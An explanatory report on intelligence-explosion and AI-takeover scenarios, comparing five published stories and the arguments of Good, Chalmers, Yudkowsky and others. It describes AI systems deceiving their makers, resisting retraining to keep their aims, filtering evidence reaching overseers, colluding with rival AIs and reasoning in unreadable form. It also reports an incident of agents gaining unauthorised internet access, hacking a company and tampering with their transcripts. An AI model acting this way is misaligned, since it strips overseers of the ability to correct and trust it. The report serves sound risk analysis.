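# Intelligence explosion scenarios: a secret AGI, its smarter successor and control of communications

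## The scenario and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines. AI companies now hand a growing share of their research to AI systems, and the leading ones aim to automate the rest.

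Several writers have turned the idea into stories of catastrophe, many of which share a plot. A government or a company builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does roughly the whole range of human intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and tells almost nobody. Its developers use it for AI research, and it designs a smarter successor. That successor, or one a few versions later, is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Its aims differ from those its makers intended, and no rival project is close enough behind to stop it. It gains influence over the channels people use to learn what is happening, agree on what to do and give orders. By the time people try to correct it or shut it down, they no longer can.

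Told in one breath, this sounds like a single event. It contains at least eight claims, and a person could accept any one of them and doubt the next:

1. Someone builds an AGI.
2. Few people know of it.
3. The AGI designs a smarter successor.
4. AI progress accelerates.
5. The successor's aims are not its makers' aims.
6. Rivals do not hold it in check.
7. It gains a hold on communications.
8. People cannot recover control.

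Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a chain like this does not automatically support the whole pathway. Each step needs a concrete meaning before anyone can test it, and the least familiar step is that an AI designs its own successor.

### How an AI could build its successor

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. They set the strength of the connections in a neural network, a program that consists of many simple processing units in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an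 algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to make that mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that works. Finally, they add software that gives the model memory, a web browser and the ability to run programs. This makes it an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

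Training a model is slow, but once its weights exist, a developer can copy them and run as many copies at once as its compute (the hardware and processing available to train and run AI systems) allows. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a research staff this could amount to. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between two million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

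That estimate assumes, as Chan and colleagues state, that an AI with the skill of an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also assumes that the company devotes all the hardware that runs its models to research, including the hardware that serves customers. The estimate is a count of workers, and discoveries won't rise in proportion to it if copies duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

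Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an example of the work such copies already do. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text for context and access to the machines. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. A person had chosen the problem, and Anthropic reported that Claude was still much worse than people at judging which goals are worth pursuing.

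An AI can build a successor without rewriting itself while it runs. Copies of an existing model would do the work around a training run: prepare the data, write and test the training code, decide which experiments are worth the compute, launch the run and evaluate the result. This would produce a new file of weights and leave the older model unchanged. The developer can then retire the older model or run it alongside the new one, which can start work on the next version. Sometimes the older model shapes the newer one directly. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", but because this method needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing models. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) relays Anthropic's view of the extreme case, in which each version of Claude would build the next with no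 human involvement. Here, "successor" means an AI system designed or trained largely by an earlier one, so a few people may still be involved.

The whole process is called recursive self-improvement, though definitions vary in scope. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to any loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, whether people do almost all of the work or none, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years. The rest of this report uses his definition because it leaves open whether progress accelerates.

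### What counts as an intelligence explosion

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three related terms: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it may set off, and a singularity is the supposed end state. Two papers from September 2026 define an intelligence explosion differently from each other. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

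A simple calculation shows how these two terms differ. Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles once a year. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month and it stays there, each year brings as much progress as twelve years did before. That is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but capability remains finite at every date. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: a year, six months, three months, and so on. These times add up to two years, so in this model capability doubles infinitely many times within two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, a property of some growth equations in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a definite date.

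Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People who use such equations typically assume that some limit takes over first, and they value the equations for fitting the steep part of the curve. So a reader could think an explosion likely in Chan and colleagues' sense and physically impossible in Cunningham and colleagues', without contradicting either paper. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has Chan and colleagues' sense. That is the sense that matters to anyone who must react in time, since a government with five weeks to respond to a year's worth of change would struggle whether or not the curve has an asymptote. It is also the vaguer of the two, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet established how to tell when an explosion has begun.

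Cunningham and colleagues spend most of their paper on a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff, computing hardware or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for an explosion that comes from better software alone. It may not be sufficient. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of the work it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress. A short spurt would not necessarily compress years into months.

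Some definitions are looser. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defines the term as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth as the result. The two parts of this definition are in tension, because if every generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last and arrives sooner, capability grows faster than any exponential. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it isn't acceleration in the sense that Chan or Cunningham and their colleagues use.

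Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, whether that takes days or decades.

### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. People have lost control when they can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these conditions. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend stays under their control, but a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough.

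Loss of control also comes in degrees, and the literature doesn't define it consistently. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot which gets around one of its guardrails is technically a case of it. The safety organisation Apollo Research sorts cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A deviation is minor and easy to stop, bounded loss of control is severe but still possible to stop, and strict loss of control is severe and persistent. Only strict loss of control fits the end of the scenario. It also comes closest to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

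Chan and colleagues describe a real incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This was much more serious than a chatbot bypassing a guardrail, but it fell short of strict loss of control, which would require agents that can keep themselves running outside their operator's infrastructure. Chan and colleagues expect only more capable systems to be able to do that.

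### Which claims can hold without the others

Cunningham and colleagues say it is a mistake to assume that AGI automatically leads to acceleration, as Good's argument appears to do. An AI might do everything a human researcher does, at the same cost, and progress could still slow down because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Companies might also keep employing people for work that AI could do, out of habit or because regulators insist. Acceleration could happen without AGI, too. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at tasks with a clear score, such as making training code more efficient, while the abilities that matter in the wider economy lag because there is too little data. A successor produced this way might be very good at designing the next model but only ordinary at influencing people, in which case the scenario would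 fail at a late stage.

Progress can also accelerate while people stay in charge. Anthropic sketches a future in which AI systems do most of the development work while humans set research directions and judge the results, so that a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. It worries that authoritarian governments or others could misuse systems that obey them in that future. In a further future that The Decoder reports from the same document, humans no longer direct the work, only compute limits the pace, and rare cases of misalignment compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

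Conversely, people can lose control of AI without any acceleration. Uuk and colleagues, drawing on an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people delegate one important decision after another because competitors do the same or because the systems seem trustworthy, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly add that delegation by itself is harmless as long as people keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system and institutions able to reverse the arrangement. Loss of control also need not be accidental, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety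 Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

The failure of rivals to check the project is another, separate failure, and it can do great damage even if the successor is perfectly obedient. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. The usual term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. The project would still control its successor in this case, but that would be little comfort to everyone else.

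Secrecy is the least speculative part of the scenario. It wouldn't require a conspiracy, because developers routinely use new systems inside the company before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Chan and colleagues point out that substantial automation of AI research could happen there with no outside visibility. But an intelligence explosion could also unfold in public and still go too fast for anyone to react. Control of communications is also separable from the rest of the scenario. A government could gain it through an AI that follows orders, and a society that depended on AI for its essential decisions could find itself unable to take them back even if its telephones and news media still worked normally.

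The claims are logically separate, but they can still be statistically dependent. Ord lists ways the improvement loop would worsen the other dangers. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or public deliberation, and it could let a single misaligned system corrupt every later one. Bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from mishaps with moderately capable systems, and would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. Multiplying eight probabilities of 80 per cent gives about 17 per cent, but this is the probability of the full sequence only if each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true. Few people who quote such figures say whether theirs do. A low probability for the full sequence would not imply a low probability of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step lowers the risk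 from that one pathway but leaves alternatives to examine, including slow delegation to systems no smarter than present ones.

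## Five published versions of the scenario

Writers have told this story many times, rarely combining the eight claims in the same way. Five versions published between 1966 and 2025 cover most of the variety. They are a thriller, three illustrations in non-fiction works and a forecast with specific dates.

### The plots

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), people give a machine control on purpose. The government of the United States of North America secretly builds a computer inside the Rocky Mountains and puts it in irreversible command of the country's nuclear weapons, believing that an unemotional machine nobody can tamper with will make the world safer. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden and announces the system to the world. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and both governments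 agree to link the two. The machines begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories beyond human science, too fast for anyone to monitor.

When the leaders cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other side's territory, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the leaders restore it. The leaders give in and the computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions kill thousands. From then on the machines rule by threat. They tap the hotline between Moscow and Washington and monitor Forbin with cameras and microphones, so he has to fake a love affair to get messages to his colleagues. A plan to disarm the warheads during routine maintenance fails because Colossus detects it. Colossus orders a successor, a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, only after taking power. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, both governments also lie to the press about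 the missile strikes. When Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it, he answers "Never!" in the film, while the novel ends on "Never?".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more abstract version in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, divides his takeover scenario into four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that increasingly helps them improve it. In the second, the AI does most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping its makers' control. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that they cannot resist.

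In Bostrom's outline, the AI improves itself instead of building a separate successor. It could start without some skills, because an AI that was excellent at AI research could use that ability to give itself social skills. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI seeking control, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. He calls each a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a rival of similar strength could not have a superpower in this sense, so the outline assumes that competitors have already fallen behind.

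Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which the machine does what its makers want. The Omega Team is a small, secretive group inside a technology company. Its AI, Prometheus, is worse than people at many things but extremely good at programming AI systems. One Friday the team starts it up and lets each version design the next, and by nightfall it can earn them money. The team knows Good's argument and fears that Prometheus might escape, so they keep it off the internet and let it learn from a stored copy of much of the web.

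The public sees only the products, which come from companies with no visible link to the team. The first products are entertainment, followed by new technology and then news channels that win wide trust. These channels gradually shift public opinion, politicians whose views suit the Omegas win elections, and national governments lose importance, until the Omegas in effect run the planet. No rival project stops them. Tegmark ends the story without saying what they plan to do with their power. Later in the book he considers what might happen if Prometheus broke free.

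*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. OpenBrain designs its models to do AI research, and each helps to build the next. Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, Agent-2 makes it three times as fast, and Agent-4, in September 2027, makes it about 50 times as fast. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. The only people who know its full abilities are the team working on it, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who steal the model a month later. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about two months behind by the autumn.

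Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks more reliably than honesty. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. Tests find suspicious but inconclusive signs of misalignment, the safety researchers write a memo, and a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two branches depending on the decision.

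In the "race" ending, the work continues. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 controls what evidence reaches the committee, becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and avoids open conflict, because people could probably still switch it off. By mid-2028 it far surpasses the best humans in every field. It reaches a private agreement with DeepCent's AI, and the two encourage an arms build-up on both sides and then propose the peace treaty that ends it. Under the treaty, a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people believe it serves the two countries. People live in great comfort for a while, and then Consensus-1 kills almost all of them.

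In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to reassess. Staff lock the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new line of models, the first of which reasons in plain English. By April 2028 this line has produced an apparently aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. China's AI, still misaligned, secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain, which Safer-4 reports in full to the White House. People remain in control, although a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials holds power over the AI.

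Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The middle of the book is a story about one such system, Sable, which a company called Galvanic trains. Sable has a long-term memory and does most of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. One night Galvanic runs it on a very large number of chips to see whether it can solve famous open problems in mathematics. During the run, without anyone at Galvanic noticing, Sable works out that it wants things its makers do not want, and it acts to keep later training from removing those aims.

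Copies of Sable get beyond the company's control and work through people, many of whom do not know whom they are helping. Sable is in no hurry to build a smarter successor because, like its makers, it cannot be sure that a smarter system would share its aims. Other companies are developing AI, but none of their systems stops Sable. Sable causes a worldwide catastrophe that leaves the survivors dependent on its help. Later it finds a way to become smarter without losing its aims, and everyone dies as it takes the planet's resources for its own use.

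| | Colossus | Bostrom's seed AI | Prometheus | OpenBrain's agents | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | The US government | Researchers, otherwise unspecified | A team inside a company | A company, later with government oversight | A company |
| Who knows? | Insiders, until the President announces it | The makers know of the AI but not of its plan | The team | Company insiders, some officials and Chinese spies, until a leak | The company knows of the AI but not of its aims |
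| How does the successor arise? | Colossus orders one after taking power | The AI improves itself | Each version designs the next, at first within hours | Each agent helps to build the next, over about two years | Sable delays until it can preserve its aims |
| How many developers? | Two states | One far ahead of the rest | One that matters | One leader, several US rivals and one in China | Several companies |
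| What part do communications play? | Surveillance and broadcasts support a nuclear threat | The AI deceives its makers and may manipulate others | News and entertainment shift public opinion | AI advises officials and filters evidence; a press leak alerts the public | Sable recruits and misleads people |
| How does it end? | The machines rule | The AI takes over, perhaps killing people | The team rules through its AI | Race: almost everyone dies. Slowdown: a small committee keeps control | Everyone dies |
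| What does the author claim? | Fiction | An illustration of an argument | A thought experiment | A forecast of one possible future | An illustration: the outcome is a prediction, the path is not |

### Secrets, rivals and decisions

A state keeps the secret in *Colossus* and a company keeps it in *Life 3.0*. OpenBrain begins alone and then shares its secret with part of the US government, which also keeps quiet because it fears China and knows AI is unpopular with voters. In these cases people are hiding a machine from other people. Sable and Bostrom's seed AI hide their intentions from their builders, which they could do even inside a company that published everything it knew. Laws that force companies to disclose their systems would expose the Omegas but might do little about Sable.

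OpenBrain and Agent-4 both conceal information, and the company's secrecy helps Agent-4 do so. Under new security rules, the company removes staff who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might talk to outsiders. These staff are also likely to take the warning signs seriously. In the slowdown ending, the company finally brings in several dozen outside researchers, who increase its alignment expertise fivefold and help uncover what Agent-4 was hiding.

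Rival AIs do not always keep each other in check in these stories. Colossus and Guardian merge, and in the race ending the American and Chinese AIs make a deal to avoid fighting each other. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's AI tries to make a similar deal, but its counterpart tells the humans. One system's loyalty protects people in that version, not the number of systems. The other three stories are less useful on this question because Prometheus has no serious competitor, Sable's competitors do not stop it, and Bostrom in effect gives his AI a decisive strategic advantage before it acts.

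The takeover also depends less on a smarter successor than the general plot suggests. Colossus rules the world before it orders a successor built, and Sable does enormous damage before it risks improving itself. Colossus hardly needs superhuman intelligence, since its makers have given it the missiles and made sure they cannot take them back. Blocking recursive self-improvement would stop Prometheus and the OpenBrain agents, but not Colossus.

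The versions differ in who could have chosen a different outcome, and when. In *Colossus*, the decision that matters is to give up control, which happens at the start of the book. In *Life 3.0*, the Omegas could change course at any time, but nobody else has any choice. Bostrom's researchers can still refuse to trust their AI, but the AI has staged the behaviour they would judge it by. Yudkowsky and Soares want the decision made even earlier, with the whole world halting large-scale development of general AI before anyone builds an AI like Sable.

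The committee's six-to-four vote is the clearest turning point in any of the five versions, but the slowdown ending also depends on luck. Agent-4's discoveries must turn out to be simple enough for people to understand, researchers must find, within about three months, a training method that works, and the President must give OpenBrain most of the computing hardware of its American rivals. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. That is a judgement about plausibility, and people who expect alignment to be easier will disagree about which steps are implausible.

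Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and about four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend either branch as a plan. Under a plan covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), the major powers would agree to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. None of the five stories shows what would happen if governments tried that.

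### What a detailed story can show

Kokotajlo and colleagues are the only writers of the five who ask readers to judge their scenario as a forecast. They write that "our goal is predictive accuracy", and they drew on trends in computing and AI performance, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also call the task impossible and the story one of many possible futures. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though the midpoints of their estimates were somewhat later. In the story, it takes a year to get from an AI that does most of a research engineer's job to one that surpasses everyone at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

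Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. "Chinese spies steal the weights of an American company's best model in February 2027" is less likely than "someone steals the weights of an advanced AI", because the broader statement could come true in many other ways. The same applies to every date, name and committee vote. Refuting one of these details, or finding them all plausible, therefore gives little evidence about the broader claim. A scenario is fairly judged by whether something of the same general kind is likely, and a single story is not enough to establish that, however carefully it was researched.

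*AI 2027* has two endings. Its authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The slowdown ending is their best guess at how people might keep control, assuming that they do, so the two endings are not meant to be equally likely.

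A concrete story exposes assumptions that a summary would hide. In AI 2027, Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason by passing long lists of numbers back through their own networks instead of writing in English. This technique, which the story calls "neuralese", could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as written words, but people cannot read it. When the story was published, its authors believed that no leading company was using the technique in its best models, and they guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. They add that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Sable's reasoning is also unreadable, so two of the bleakest recent versions rely on an engineering choice that outsiders can watch for and that companies could decline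 to make.

Critics can also score dated claims. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, which by his co-authors' account got many things wrong but correctly predicted AI systems that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That is a respectable record on technology and policy over a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about how a superhuman AI would deal with a government, because no forecast about that has ever been tested. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare predicting what such an AI would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and they describe their forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially better grounded than the rest.

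Yudkowsky and Soares make the bolder claim that errors in the story of Sable don't matter, because some other path would lead to the same end. They compare this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Its opponent cannot predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. The comparison works only if superior intelligence decides the contest, as it does in chess when both players start with the same pieces. A strong human player can beat Stockfish if the program starts without its queen, and an AI in a data centre starts without factories, soldiers or a power supply of its own. Agent-5 holds back in late 2027 for this reason. An AI might acquire what it lacks given enough time and trust, but the argument then needs evidence that people would keep providing both.

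*Superintelligence 8* quotes a related doubt about Bostrom's book from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom infers from the human case that a modest gain in brainpower can bring an enormous gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, far cleverer but not in control of our lives. One commenter in the same discussion thinks that people owe their power more to language and shared knowledge than to raw intelligence. That would weaken Davis's point, since AI systems can share what they know far more easily than people can. Neither reply shows how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring, and every scenario with a superintelligence has to assume an answer.

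The five versions are connected, so it would be a mistake to count them as five independent opinions. The Omegas have read Good. Larsen, who co-wrote the OpenBrain story, used to do research at Yudkowsky's institute, and the reading group that summarised Bostrom's chapter followed a guide from the same institute. People who have read each other's work and talked to each other for years tend to imagine similar futures, whether or not those futures are likely.

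## The argument that a machine could design its own superior

All five stories assume that an AI could build something smarter than itself or make itself smarter. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject). I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on early computer designs, described how this could happen.

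### Good's argument and its proviso

The famous passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, it has six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses anyone, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
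4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.
6. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the first such machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument depends heavily on the repetition in step 4, which he does not state and Ord describes as implicit. If people build the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine they can build. By definition it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine only if a better machine is always a better designer of machines. Even then, the gains might shrink at every step and add up to very little.

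Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's proviso, but most of the philosophers and researchers discussed below end their quotation before it. Gizmodo notes that people also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought that humanity needed this machine and also that it might not cooperate. His proviso limits the claim that people would benefit, but it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, since a disobedient machine could design successors just as well. The condition is awkward because people would be relying on the machine to tell them how to control it.

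Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which doesn't refute the mechanism, but no date could be derived from the six steps.

### Chalmers's three stages

Good's six steps start with a machine far beyond human ability. He thought people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to design one, and much of his paper sketches a theory of how the brain represents meaning and memory. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued for such a machine in stages, without relying on a particular theory of the brain. He argued that there will be AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average person; that AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent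 person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is a more demanding standard than what most writers mean by "superintelligence".

His case for AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. He adds that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does.

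In David Chalmers's argument, the step from human-level AI to smarter-than-human AI (AI+) relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since "better sex" does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. But if machine learning produces a human-level system, then a better algorithm or longer training will probably produce a better one. This part of the argument still holds up well, since today's leading models come from machine learning.

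In Chalmers's argument for the step to AI++, each system creates another that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio. This requires a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. So machines can keep designing their own superiors without causing an explosion. Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach AI++, and only for one type of system.

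Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every stage. A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war, another disaster, or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motives. People might not want to build AI+, governments might prevent it, or an AI+ might decline to create a successor because its designers made it that way or because a successor would not serve its interests. Sable hesitates for this last reason. Chalmers considered motives the most likely obstacle, though cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point told him that their government would not block the research, since a foreign power might then get there first.

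### How much improvement each improvement buys

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. A better AI does more or better thinking, and its developers, or the AI itself, can use that thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed AI. He asked how much further improvement each improvement produces, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

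He illustrates it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, but warns that uranium is not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes, so Fermi had plenty of time to shut the reaction down, which he did after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. A loop's speed therefore depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as on how large they are.

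Yudkowsky describes three positions on the returns to reinvestment in AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns fall off so sharply that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If performance rises with the logarithm of effort, for example, a million units of effort might produce six units of performance. Putting those six units back in raises the total to about 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly better than break-even, as they are for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate about the speed of AI progress. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI can reinvest its gains quickly by improving its software or acquiring existing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

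Yudkowsky favours the third position, mainly on evidence from human evolution. If better brains became exponentially harder to produce, natural selection should have needed far longer for each advance than for the one before. Yet *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, a much smaller-brained ancestor. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) summarises his further argument about brain size. A bigger brain has drawbacks, so selection favours one only while the benefits of the extra tissue outweigh them. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years, which suggests that extra tissue became more valuable over time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. People then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use those gains to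 make their own brains larger or faster. An AI could do so, and he therefore expects its growth to be much steeper.

Yudkowsky calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified", and there are other reasons for caution. Problems that are hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa. His examples are wheels and steel bones, which no animal has evolved. Bigger brains may also have become more useful because there was more to learn from other people, in which case their growth is partly evidence about culture. If our ancestors' brains had stopped growing early, humans would not exist to study the question, so the one lineage we can study closely may have been unusually lucky.

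The largest gap in the argument is that hominids did not design their children's brains. At most, the fossil record indicates how hard it was for natural selection to find the next improvement. The argument still has some force, because if improvements did not get much harder to find, a designer that became more capable with each one should speed up. But it works only if improvements in AI also don't get much harder to find, and the fossil record can't show whether that is true.

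### Is intelligence one quantity?

In his stages, Chalmers assumes that people can rank systems by intelligence. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, disagrees. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the essay Yudkowsky was replying to, Chollet attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to a misunderstanding of intelligence and of self-improving systems. In passages that Yudkowsky quotes, he argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since an octopus is good at being an octopus and a person at being human. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

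Yudkowsky answers that we don't face all possible problems. Most of them have no pattern, whereas our world has many. His example is predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next toss is heads, so after 150 heads and 75 tails the probability is about two-thirds. A rule that always gives 73 per cent does slightly better if that is the true figure, but very badly if the true figure is 7 per cent. Laplace's rule soon does well in both cases. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and can predict each toss. One method can therefore be more general than another in a world like ours without being good at everything, and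 Good's and Chalmers's arguments require only that kind of generality.

Chalmers also has a version that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires some ability, such as programming, where systems that have more of it can create systems with even more. It also requires that other abilities people care about increase with it. The difficulty then lies in the second requirement, because runaway progress in programming might bring much less progress in science or persuasion, as in the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model.

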